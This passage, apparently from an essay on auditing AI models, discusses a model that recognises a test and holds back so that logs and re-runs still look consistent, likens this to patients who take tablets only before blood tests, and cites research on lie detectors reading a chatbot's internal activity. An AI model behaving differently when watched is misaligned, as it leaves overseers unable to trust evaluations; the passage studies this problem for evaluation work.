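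A model can also recognise a test and hold back. The log, the hash chain, the signed statement and the re-run may then all agree, because the model did give those answers. Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who take their tablets only in the few days before a blood test. The nurse records a true reading, but it is little evidence of whether the patient took the tablets in other weeks. A count of leftover tablets can sometimes expose these patients. The closest equivalent for a developer is to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but the records of ordinary use contain customers' private conversations.

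Examining a model's internal activity may help more than any log. But in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, giving a detector more of a chatbot's internal activity did not always help it catch kinds of lies it had not been trained on.
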